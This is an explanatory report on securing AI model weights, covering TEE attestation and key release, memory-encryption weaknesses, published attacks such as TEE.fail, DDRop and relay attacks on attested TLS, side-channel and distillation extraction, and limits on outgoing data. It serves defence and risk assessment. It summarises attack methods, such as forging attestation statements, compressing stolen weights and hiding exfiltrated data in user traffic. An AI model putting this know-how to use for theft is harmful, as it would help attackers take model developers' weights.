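The alternative is to make the TEE good enough to run the whole model. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects language models on phones with TrustZone, and names the conflict between saving memory and running quickly as one of the main problems. Servers are further ahead, because NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have their own TEEs. *From Models to Services* reports a slowdown below 7% for most language-model queries on the Hopper generation. With so small a slowdown, there is little reason to split a model, but the secrecy of the weights then depends on the security of the TEE, which was taken for granted in all the attacks on split models.

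## Encrypted memory and attestation on cloud servers

A developer who runs a whole model inside a server's TEE relies on memory encryption and access controls to keep the weights from the machine's operator, and uses attestation to decide which machines may receive the decryption key. A failure of attestation can be worse than a leak from memory, because the developer's key server may then give an attacker the key to all the weights.

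### How the key reaches the server

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in TEEs, released an open standard for this exchange, the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how it works:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to a server that someone else controls.
2. The program that will run the model asks a key broker, which holds the decryption key, for a challenge that works only once.
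3. The CPU and, if the developer requires it, the GPU sign statements covering the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a transport key for this launch.
4. The broker checks the signatures and the certificates behind them, whether anyone has revoked those certificates, and whether the statements are fresh.
5. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only the attested program can open. The program then decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

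The measurement is a digest of the software, so it changes if the operator adds code that copies the weights out. The single-use challenge stops the operator from presenting an old statement. The developer can also withdraw access if conditions change.

OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. But in the public demonstration, the broker and the protected program run together in one ordinary process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 tests check the logic of the protocol but skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU, so a developer who passes them all still has to test the actual server.

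### What the hardware encrypts

Intel SGX protects part of a single program, called an enclave, even from the machine's administrator. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. They shield it from the hypervisor, the operator's software for running virtual machines. Developers can move existing programs into a protected virtual machine without rewriting them. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is giving up SGX in favour of TDX.

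NVIDIA's confidential computing extends the protected area from the CPU to the GPU:

| System | What it isolates | What it encrypts |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | That part's main memory |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | The virtual machine's main memory |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The virtual machine's main memory |
| NVIDIA confidential computing | Work on one or more GPUs | Data moving between CPU and GPU, and between GPUs |

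The last row omits the GPU's own memory. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights are unencrypted in this memory, and access controls determine which code may read them. Encrypting it would slow down every calculation, because the GPU reads the weights each time it runs the model. The memory chips share a package with the GPU, so an attacker cannot simply plug a device in between, as they could with a server CPU's removable memory modules.

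*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the two parts work together on a server with Intel CPUs. The GPU starts in a confidential state, and the remote party checks statements from both TDX and the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after both checks succeed.

According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), the operator still launches the virtual machines and assigns GPUs to them, and on NVIDIA's B300 servers it also manages the switches that connect the GPUs. On the previous generation, a customer who wanted several protected GPUs had to take a whole group of connected ones, but a B300 server can divide its GPUs among customers, who then share the switches. Each customer can verify the GPU's mode and the parts of the switch network visible from its own virtual machine. The rest is difficult for outsiders to check because NVIDIA's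 system is proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

### Who uses these systems

Google Cloud offers virtual machines with H100 GPUs under TDX, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Meta uses TEEs in Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 75% of organizations were adopting confidential computing. However, one of the survey's two sponsors was the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology. The figure also covers all uses of confidential computing.

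Most of these uses protect customers' data. The new standard, by contrast, "protects the model from the customer", according to OPAQUE's Imran Siddique. AI labs have a reason to want that, because some customers insist on running valuable models on infrastructure they control, including national clouds. There seems to be little public evidence of how many labs already protect their own weights this way.

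### Encryption that repeats itself

All three CPU systems use deterministic encryption on current servers, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext under one key. Yuan, Liu and colleagues, in *HyperTheft*, give the general form:

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, where m = T(a)

Here v is the value, a its address, P the encryption function and T a function that turns the address into a mask. Different addresses have different masks, so two copies of a value in different places look unrelated. But the formula doesn't change over time, so if a program writes 0, then 7, then 0 again to one address, an observer can tell that the first ciphertext matches the third.

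Designers could prevent this by encrypting with a counter that changes with every write, but the chip would have to store and fetch the counters. With an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data, for example, a terabyte of memory would need 125 gigabytes of counters. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that the older SGX for PCs avoided deterministic encryption but covered only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up that protection to cover a terabyte. A large language model would not fit in 512 megabytes, so the change that made TEEs useful for such models also weakened the TEEs' encryption.

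### Copying a model's function from ciphertext

Yuan and colleagues showed in 2024 that repeated ciphertexts can reveal a model's function. On AMD SEV, a malicious hypervisor could see the ciphertext of a protected virtual machine. A neural network writes intermediate results to the same addresses repeatedly, and whether consecutive results match depends partly on the weights.

These matches do not reveal every weight, and a model with a few wrong weights may be useless. The team therefore trained a separate network, called a hyper-network, instead of trying to recover the weights individually. The hyper-network takes the record of matches and produces weights for a new model that does the same job. For a yes-or-no task, the attacker needs a record of only one run. The attacker must know the type of input, such as chest X-rays, and the type of task, but does not need to query the model, know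 its architecture or have examples of the categories it recognizes.

Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, which were between 77% and 97% accurate on test data. They call these copies functionally equivalent to the originals, but mean only that the copies can do the same task, which is a looser standard than matching the originals' outputs. Guessing on a yes-or-no task is already about 50% accurate when the two answers are equally common, so a copy with 77% accuracy has captured only part of the original's ability. It would be a poor substitute for a good medical classifier, though a copy with 97% accuracy might be worth stealing.

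AMD's newest server chips offer ciphertext hiding, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. On Intel's systems, even an administrator cannot normally read the ciphertext, so an attack that relies on reading it would require physical access.

### Two studies of models in SGX

Yuan and colleagues described neural networks as largely free of the usual software side channels, because a network performs the same sequence of operations whatever its weights are. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, found an exception in the activation functions. Many of these compute an exponential, which standard math libraries do with different code for different ranges of input. On SGX, a malicious operating system can pause a program after every instruction and see which parts of memory the program is using, so the operating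 system can tell which code ran.

The attacker varies the network's input until the function switches from one piece of code to another. At that point the neuron's sum is at a known threshold:

w·x + b = threshold

Each such point gives an equation for the unknown weights. In a network with 11 inputs, the team recovered every weight and bias in the first layer, with an average error below 1% after about 20 runs per weight. With 55 runs, the results were accurate to more than five decimal places. An earlier method that used only the model's answers needed about 100 runs per weight. The team recovered only some weights in deeper layers, and only under certain conditions.

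Intel leaves it to developers to write SGX programs whose memory use does not depend on secrets. Spielman and colleagues therefore exposed a fault in machine-learning software, not in a protection Intel had promised. They found functions with similar faults in many popular libraries, and language models use several activation functions based on exponentials. Developers of machine-learning libraries have mostly optimized for speed, while cryptographic developers have spent years removing memory use that depends on secrets.

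Park, Kong and colleagues, in *DNN Latency Sequencing*, presented at the NDSS conference in 2026, used the same ability to pause an enclave. They measured how long each instruction took and worked out the network's architecture from the sequence of times. The attacker must know which software library the model uses and be able to run the model repeatedly:

| Library | Architecture recovered correctly |
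|---|---|
| Darknet | 97.3% |
| TensorFlow Lite | 96.4% |
| ONNX Runtime | 93.6% |

This attack did not recover weights. Park and colleagues note that an earlier attack recovered weights from SGX using power readings available to software, but only for networks with ReLU activations. Intel has since updated its chips to obscure those readings when SGX is on.

All these attacks targeted models running on CPUs. No published attack appears to have used such software side channels to recover a large language model's weights from an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode.

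### TEE.fail

An attacker with physical access can use a device called an interposer to read ciphertext from the wires between the processor and its memory. In 2025, two teams demonstrated such attacks, named WireTap and Battering RAM, on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap recorded ciphertext and matched repeated patterns to known values. Battering RAM also interfered with the memory addresses. Newer servers use DDR5, which is faster and harder to tap. Earlier research had estimated the cost of a memory-tapping setup at about $170,000.

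Chuang and colleagues used second-hand equipment to build a DDR5 memory interposer for under $1,000. An attacker using it also needs control of the server's operating system. The researchers tested it on current Intel and AMD servers, first attacking the keys used for attestation.

On an Intel server, all attestation statements depend on a key held by one small Intel-signed enclave. The enclave uses this key to make ECDSA signatures, and its signing code reads table entries according to the bits of a secret nonce. Because the memory encryption is deterministic, each entry has a recognizable ciphertext, so the order of the reads reveals the nonce. As with Google's Titan, the private key can then be computed from the nonce. The team needed to observe only one signature.

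The machine was fully up to date, and Intel's attestation service rated it as trusted. With the machine's key, the team could sign false statements that any software on any computer was running in SGX or TDX. The forgery also worked against NVIDIA's system, which relies on the protected virtual machine on the CPU. The team presented a genuine GPU statement from a different computer as its own. It then ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection, and they still passed NVIDIA's checks.

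The AMD server had ciphertext hiding turned on, but this didn't stop the attack because the feature blocks the hypervisor, not a device on the memory bus. The team extracted a signing key on that server from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. OpenSSL's constant-time code met the usual standard for resisting timing attacks. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

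The team did not steal a model, but a forged statement would defeat the key-release sequence at step 4. Pogorelec notes that a signature made by an attacker with an extracted key looks the same as one made by the hardware. The broker would therefore send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, giving the attacker an exact copy of all the weights. In the power-analysis attacks on GPUs, by contrast, researchers spent days on measurements and recovered parts of one or two layers.

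### Is physical access out of scope?

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three generations of the company's server processors as affected and states that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation because it also considers these attacks out of scope. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the encryption in existing processors. The weakness will last as long as the hardware stays in use, as with the FPGA decryption engines that Xilinx could not repair.

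TEE.fail therefore did not break Intel's or AMD's claims, as defined earlier, but it did break the promises of some services built on their chips. For example, BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system, handles millions of dollars a month and uses TDX so that its users do not have to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit from them unnoticed.

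The security expert Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejects the exclusion of physical attacks. He argues that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access, since their purpose is to keep the cloud provider from seeing what it computes. The chipmakers' position is more reasonable for large data centres, where few people can reach a server and cameras may record those who do. But customers need to know about the exclusion. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude physical attacks, that none states this prominently, and that many users describe the protection incorrectly.

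### Dropped writes

TEE.fail only observed memory traffic. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device that also interferes with DDR5 memory, making it discard chosen writes without alerting the processor. The processor later reads the old value and treats it as current.

This works because the encryption lacks freshness, a guarantee that a value is the latest one written, so old ciphertext still decrypts correctly. Designers also gave up freshness to cover large memories. In August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* still listed replay, the reuse of old data, among the kinds of tampering that the hardware detects.

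The attack affects TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. On TDX, the team started a virtual machine and replaced that machine's measurement with the measurement of approved software. Intel's firmware then signed a valid statement containing the false measurement, so the team did not need to extract a signing key. The team also switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode and copied its memory in readable form. This second attack worked only in TDX's default mode, but the forged measurement also worked in a stronger optional mode.

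The parts for one device cost $159, not counting research and assembly. An attacker who already controls the server's software can install the device in minutes and do everything else remotely. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest the attacker could be a technician, someone who tampers with a server during delivery, or a government that compels access. The device runs at the memory's full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which an alert customer might notice.

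### Breaks that need only software

Other recent attacks fall within the vendors' threat models. SEV-SNP keeps a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and a security processor sets up this table when the server starts. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that corrupted this setup. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack worked every time, gave a malicious host full access to protected memory and could forge attestation.

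In November, ETH Zurich researchers disclosed a separate flaw in the same start-up process. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that leaves part of the table uninitialized while the server's checks still pass. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on one recent AMD processor. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor, the server's start-up firmware and a device such as a graphics card. AMD's threat model treats both the hypervisor and the firmware as untrusted, so Mior defeats a protection that is meant to hold even when an attacker controls them. The attack also worked with ciphertext hiding turned on.

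Skyfall, disclosed the same week by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, reads data that a protected virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. To make this easier, they changed the machine's own software to pause while the key was in the processor, though they say a real attacker could reach the same point another way.

| Attack | Date | Target | Attacker's access | Result |
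|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Device on memory bus, control of software | Attestation key extracted |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | SEV-SNP | Software only | Memory read and changed, attestation forged |
| DDRop | September 2026 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Device on memory bus, control of software | Memory read and attestation forged on TDX |
| Mior | November 2026 | SEV-SNP | Software only | Memory read and changed, attestation forged |
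| Skyfall | November 2026 | SEV-SNP | Software only | Disk-encryption key recovered |

These software flaws can be repaired, unlike the weakness behind TEE.fail. AMD lists fixes for Mior and Skyfall dated August, three months before the flaws became public, and planned to give server makers further firmware in November and December. Customers depend on the server's maker and operator to install the firmware. An operator who wants the weights has no reason to install it, so a key broker should refuse machines with outdated firmware.

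The attacks on the ownership table also follow the pattern of the older chips, because each repair closed one route to the table and left another open. Some of the same researchers had already corrupted the table in 2025 with an attack called RMPocalypse. Mior does not depend on the flaw that AMD repaired after Fabricked.

### Attesting one machine and connecting to another

Attestation can fail even if the hardware is sound. A genuine statement shows that a protected machine exists somewhere, but the key broker must also verify that it is connected to that machine. Many services combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that these combinations do not verify the server's identity. An attacker can divert a connection to any other server that runs the same software in a TEE,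 so one compromised TEE anywhere could endanger every connection of this kind.

In a relay attack, the attacker passes on a genuine statement from a protected machine, but the client ends up encrypting its data to the attacker's machine. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, used automated proof software to examine seven ways of tying the statement to the connection during setup, and found that none prevented relays. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, the same as Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL.

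SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected systems. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered both vulnerable, while another company, Privasys, had switched to performing attestation after the connection is set up. They also compare their score with lower ones for hardware attacks and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. That comparison is unreliable because TEE.fail, which vendors had ruled out of scope, has no score.

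In the better-designed systems, the relay requires the server's temporary private key, so the practical danger depends on how an attacker could obtain it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, the key could leak only through a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues disagree, arguing that software faults and poor random numbers could also expose it. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could produce insufficiently random values, but they do not show that it exposed a key in any attested connection.

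Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the finding but objects to headlines that called confidential computing broken, since the researchers defeated a way of using attestation, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna sells confidential-computing software, so it has an interest in this reading, but the available fixes support it. Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the connection is set up and including a secret that only its two ends share. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that checks whether the connection's temporary key came from inside the TEE and holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds. The system requires no changes to existing applications.

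### Approved machines and trusted buildings

No protocol can repair the memory encryption of processors already in use. Chuang and colleagues report that services have begun to verify that a server is in a secure cloud facility. A stricter option is to list the individual processors known to be in safe places and give keys only to those. *TEE Anchor* takes a related approach, in which a known organization vouches for the machine.

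A list of approved machines greatly limits the harm from one extracted attestation key. Without the list, an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to impersonate a protected machine anywhere. The list makes keys from other machines useless, so the attacker has to reach an approved machine inside a guarded building. Developers can also avoid TDX's default mode, require ciphertext hiding on AMD servers and insist on current firmware. These measures block some of the published attacks, but none stops a device on the memory bus from recording repeated ciphertext.

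Relying on a trusted building means trusting whoever runs it, which TEEs were supposed to make unnecessary. An AI lab may accept this if it rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears intruders or a few dishonest employees. A trusted building helps much less when a customer insists on running the model in its own data centre, because the customer controls the building and the approved machines in it, and may be the party the lab wants to protect the weights from.

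## Where protecting weights differs from protecting a key

TEE.fail put a whole model at risk by extracting one short signing key. Weights and keys are both secret numbers inside a chip, but they differ in size, how exact a stolen copy must be, whether the owner can replace them, and how much their outputs reveal. Some of these differences help the defender and others help the thief.

### Size

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each. That comes to

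1.8 × 10¹² × 16 = 2.88 × 10¹³ bits

or 3.6 terabytes. The table compares this with a key and with the small adapter described earlier:

| Secret | Size in bits | Compared with the key |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 256 | 1 |
| Adapter with 32,768 weights of 16 bits | 524,288 | 2,048 times |
| 1.8 trillion weights of 4 bits | 7.2 trillion | 28 billion times |
| 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits | 28.8 trillion | 113 billion times |

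Weights are much larger than a key, which mostly helps the defender. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organization RAND (2024), notes that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel, because side channels carry little information at a time. Even a thief who can already read the weights has to move terabytes of data unnoticed.

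But RAND also notes that a side channel could instead reveal a key that decrypts the weights. Anyone with the encrypted file then needs only the 256-bit key to recover all 28.8 trillion bits of the weights. The encryption of FPGA designs failed in this way. The owner of an edge device already has the encrypted file, so the model's size offers no protection against this attack. In a guarded data centre, the thief would still have to get the file out.

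Size also gives little protection when large amounts of data can get out at once. In one of RAND's examples, in 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, about ten times the size of the model above, because an access token covered more data than intended.

### Tolerance of error

An AES key with one wrong bit decrypts data into nonsense. An attacker who has almost the whole key can correct it by trial, since a 256-bit key can have one wrong bit in only 256 ways and two in 32,640. The attacker knows when the key is right because the data becomes readable. But if more than a few dozen bits are unknown, the search is impractical and the partial key is useless.

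A model gets worse gradually as its weights become less accurate, which helps the thief. Brown and colleagues used this to study how small a stolen model could be. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs efficiently, but a thief can accept a damaged file and repair the model later with a little extra training. The team compressed two open models, retrained them briefly and gave them a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%:

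| Model | Bits per weight | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | Uncompressed | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | Uncompressed | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 48.5% |

Brown and colleagues conclude that thieves could compress models 16 to 100 times with minimal loss. The result for the smaller model supports the lower figure, since that model lost only 1.6 points at about fourteenfold compression. The larger model lost 22 points under milder compression, though the team retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. The figure of 100 comes mainly from Llama 3 70B. Its compressed weights stayed close to the originals, but the team did not test the compressed model's capabilities.

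These results apply to a thief who starts with every weight. Error tolerance is less helpful to someone who has to recover the weights by measuring a chip. Compression makes small errors throughout the model, but side-channel attacks can make large ones, such as a weight that is wrong by a factor of 256. Even when Qaiss and colleagues accepted approximate copies, their simulated attack succeeded on shallower networks but not on ResNet-18.

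### Functional equivalence

Most thieves want what a model can do, so a functionally equivalent copy is enough for them. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a copy's accuracy, which is how well it does a task, from its fidelity, which is how closely it matches the original on all inputs. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate may agree on only 80% of inputs, because they can make mistakes on different inputs.

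A key normally has one correct value, but many sets of weights compute the same function, and a thief can use any of them. For example, the neurons in a hidden layer of ten can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing the network's output, provided each neuron's connections move with it.

*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) shows how much easier it can be to aim for a working copy. The attack combined side-channel measurements of a microcontroller with the labels the model output. The larger of the two main targets had 1.7 million weights, nearly twice the previous record for this kind of extraction and far more than anyone has recovered from a GPU. The copy agreed with the original on 93.2% of inputs. A copy of a shortened MobileNet, an image network, agreed on 88.4%.

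The team then used the copies to design adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. About 96% of these also fooled the original models. A copy that disagreed with its original on one input in nine was therefore almost as useful for this purpose as the original, but it would be less useful to someone who wanted to sell a medical classifier.

A thief has even less to steal if part of the model is public or unnecessary. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs only 4 bits of each weight, and to plan for an effective size at most a tenth of the model's size in memory. Many large models consist of separate "experts", only some of which handle a given input, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Horvath and colleagues observed that when a company fine-tunes an open model, only the fine-tuned part is secret.

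### Replacing a secret

The owner of a key can often limit its use or replace it, as a bank does when it cancels a card. A model uses the same weights for every query, so an attacker can keep collecting traces as long as the model is in service. If the weights leak, the developer can train a new model, but the old one keeps working for whoever has it. When RAND published its report, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. The report cites leaks from Meta in 2023 and from Mistral, a French developer, in early 2024.

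Being able to replace a stolen key helps much less when the key protects weights. If a thief has both an encrypted model and its key, changing the key protects only future copies. Some keys are also hard to replace because the flaw is in the chip, as Xilinx's customers found.

Developers could try to make weights behave more like changeable keys. Brown and colleagues tested a proposal to keep altering a model's weights without changing what it computes, so that fragments stolen on different days do not fit together. This is possible because some parts of a language model depend only on the product of two tables of weights, and the tables can change while their product stays the same, just as 6 × 2 and 3 × 4 both equal 12. But an attacker can use the unchanged product to match the fragments. The team restored a working version of one layer with only tens of training steps. Restoring a whole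 model seemed much harder, so the defence might still delay an attacker somewhat.

They had more success with a hidden watermark, a pattern of small changes to the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Computing the watermark for one layer took a tenth of a second. It survived further ordinary training, but they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A watermark could help a developer trace a leak or sue, but it would not stop anyone from running the stolen model.

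A stolen model cannot be recalled. It loses commercial value as better models appear, which partly makes up for this, but it keeps any dangerous capabilities it has.

### What the outputs reveal

A model's answers always carry some information about its weights, whereas an attacker can see any number of a sound cipher's inputs and outputs without learning its key. RAND gives an example of a defective cipher, COMP128-1, which was used to authenticate mobile phones. Attackers could learn its key after repeated use, although its designers had meant to prevent this.

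In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two OpenAI language models, ada and babbage, for under $20, using only the answers available to customers. The final layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token the model might produce next. In the open model LLaMA 7B, it turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores. Because the scores are all calculated from a much shorter list, enough of them reveal both the list's length and the table of weights that produced them, up to an unavoidable ambiguity. For GPT-3.5 the team recovered only the length of the list, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost under $2,000.

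That layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, it has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. Carlini and colleagues explain that methods for extracting whole networks do not work on production language models because these models are much larger, take text as input instead of numbers that can be adjusted freely, and contain components that those methods cannot handle.

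Distillation avoids the problem by training a new model to imitate the target's answers. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines. The researchers bought outputs from OpenAI and Cohere and trained their own models to reproduce them accurately at modest cost. General language models are harder to imitate, and Brown and colleagues note that the copies typically perform significantly worse than the original. A provider can also limit queries and watch for suspicious patterns.

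Masking, hiding and TEEs do nothing against distillation, because the thief uses the model as any customer would. For a model on public sale, hardware protection therefore preserves only the original's advantage over the best available imitation. It is more valuable for a model that a lab keeps for its own use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes such a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because an adversary could use them for distillation.

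### Cost and shortcuts

A security key makes one signature when its owner logs in, so hardly anyone notices if protection makes the calculation several times slower. A language model uses its weights for every token it produces. If masking tripled the work, a company with 10,000 accelerators would need another 20,000 to provide the same service. The expense of the extra hardware may push designers towards shortcuts that attackers can exploit.

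If that explanation is right, designs should often have failed where a safer option was known but impractical, and several did. Split models reused their noise, and ArrowCloak used a single secret direction, because the safer versions needed too much computation. Makers of server processors dropped counters from memory encryption so that they could protect more memory.

AMD's start-up flaws and the relay attacks on attestation, however, came from mistakes in complicated systems, and there is no sign that a slower design would have avoided them. Designers of key-holding chips also took shortcuts. MDPL relied on one mask bit for a whole circuit, and the software in both the Titan and the YubiKey left countermeasures out of signature checking to save time.

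Saving work can be safe. Athanasiou and colleagues reused a few random numbers throughout a masked layer and proved that first-order security survived. The cases therefore support distrusting reused randomness or a simplified secret only when no proof covers it. Designers of protection for weights are tempted to save work more often, because every query adds to the computation their protection requires.

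### Easier ways in

A security key's secret is meant to exist only inside its chip, so a thief has to attack the chip or the software on it. Weights exist in several copies, and researchers, engineers and many programs need to use them. Side-channel attacks are only one of the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND listed after interviewing 32 experts. Others include bribery, stolen passwords, unpatched software, compromised suppliers and forgotten copies.

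The experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk, but disagreed widely about side channels. Some of the incidents RAND cites needed little sophistication. Attackers got into the password company LastPass through a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. Masking a processor would not have prevented that attack. RAND stresses that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another.

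RAND defines five security levels. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, while level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading AI companies at roughly level 3. An attacker who can get past level 3 defenses by ordinary hacking has little reason to spend years studying a chip.

Hardware becomes more important at the higher security levels, where the easier routes of attack are closed. The experts overwhelmingly supported TEEs, and RAND includes them at level 4, provided they resist physical attack. RAND noted that GPU TEEs did not meet this condition in 2024, and vendors still exclude physical attacks from their threat models. At level 5, RAND also recommends adding noise and time delays against side channels, both hiding methods that chip designers already use. It calls for eight independent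 layers of security rather than relying on any one of these defences.

Weights are still easier to secure than the knowledge used to create them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that people can share some of it in a brief conversation. Weights are a single large file, so a developer can keep them in one place and control what leaves it.

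### Limiting what leaves the building

Because weights are so large, they can be protected by limiting how much data can be sent out, a defence that would be useless for keys. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. RAND gives the example of a server that can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years, while a 256-bit key would take less than a third of a second.

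For level 4, RAND suggests that hardware should limit each protected site's total output per year to a fraction of the weights' size, such as 5%. The limit has to apply to everyone combined. In another RAND example, researchers receive 1 gigabyte a month each and there are at most 50 accounts, so the total could reach 600 gigabytes a year. The limit also has to allow for compression. A thief who could compress a model sixteenfold, to 6.25% of its original size, could extract all of it in 15 months under a limit of 5% a year. This is one reason RAND advises assuming that the weights' effective size is much smaller.

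The experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are extremely useful and compatible with normal work or ineffective and very disruptive. Each view is reasonable for some kinds of service. Brown and colleagues estimate that a popular chatbot has 100 million daily users who each receive about 240,000 bits of text a day. The total is 24 trillion bits a day, or 83% of the size of their 1.8-trillion-weight model. A single site would use up a yearly limit of 5% of the model's size in about an hour and a half, so the company would need about 6,000 separately limited sites to serve this traffic all year.

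A thief could hide stolen data in this traffic. Brown and colleagues modelled an attacker who has already broken into the server and read the weights, controls up to 200,000 accounts and hides data in a tenth of what they receive. Their upper estimates give the following times:

| What each user receives daily | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
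| 10 pages of text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |

The estimate assumes a 0.1% chance of detection each day. For text alone, the attacker would escape detection about 0.25% of the time without compression and 83% of the time with it. The assumed chance of detection does not rise when the attacker is more active, and at 32-fold compression the stolen copy would probably be noticeably worse than the original.

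*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes the balance in similar terms. Large weights and predictable traffic favour the defender, but customers expect to make a very large number of queries, which helps the attacker. Text compresses much better than weights, so *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests having the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full replies.

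Limits on outgoing data suit models that a lab uses internally, because fewer of their outputs have to leave. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab that is close to automating its own research. They propose physical limits on every connection out of the area that holds the weights, so that the limits hold even if nobody detects the theft. The drawbacks are serious, since larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices, and training one model across several sites might become infeasible.

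In 2024, RAND considered level 5 not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that developers could use proven technology, including one-way data links, to build level-5 centres for running models. These centres would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response. RAND still calls for detailed design and prototypes.

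None of this protects an edge device or a server in a customer's own building. The customer controls how data leaves that hardware and may already have the encrypted weights.

### The case for the precedent and the case against

The best argument that the older record applies to weights is that every system that encrypts them depends on short secrets for decryption and attestation. The chips that hold these secrets leak in ways researchers have studied since the 1990s. A thief who recovers the right key doesn't have to measure any weights, so the record on keys applies regardless of the model's size. The surrounding hardware is also more complex than a smartcard, its makers have more reason to save computation, and a theft is permanent. On this view, smartcards were easier to protect, and designers still needed decades to do it well.

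The best argument against applying this record to model weights is that it mostly concerns attackers who had the chip in their hands and needed only a few hundred bits. A developer can deny them both advantages by keeping its servers in a guarded building and limiting what data leaves. An attacker who then recovers a key still has no encrypted file to use it on. Measuring the weights directly would mean recovering billions of numbers through many layers, which nobody has done even for a realistic small model on an accelerator. Bribing an employee or training another model to imitate the model's answers would often be cheaper, so the chip only needs to be harder to attack than those alternatives.

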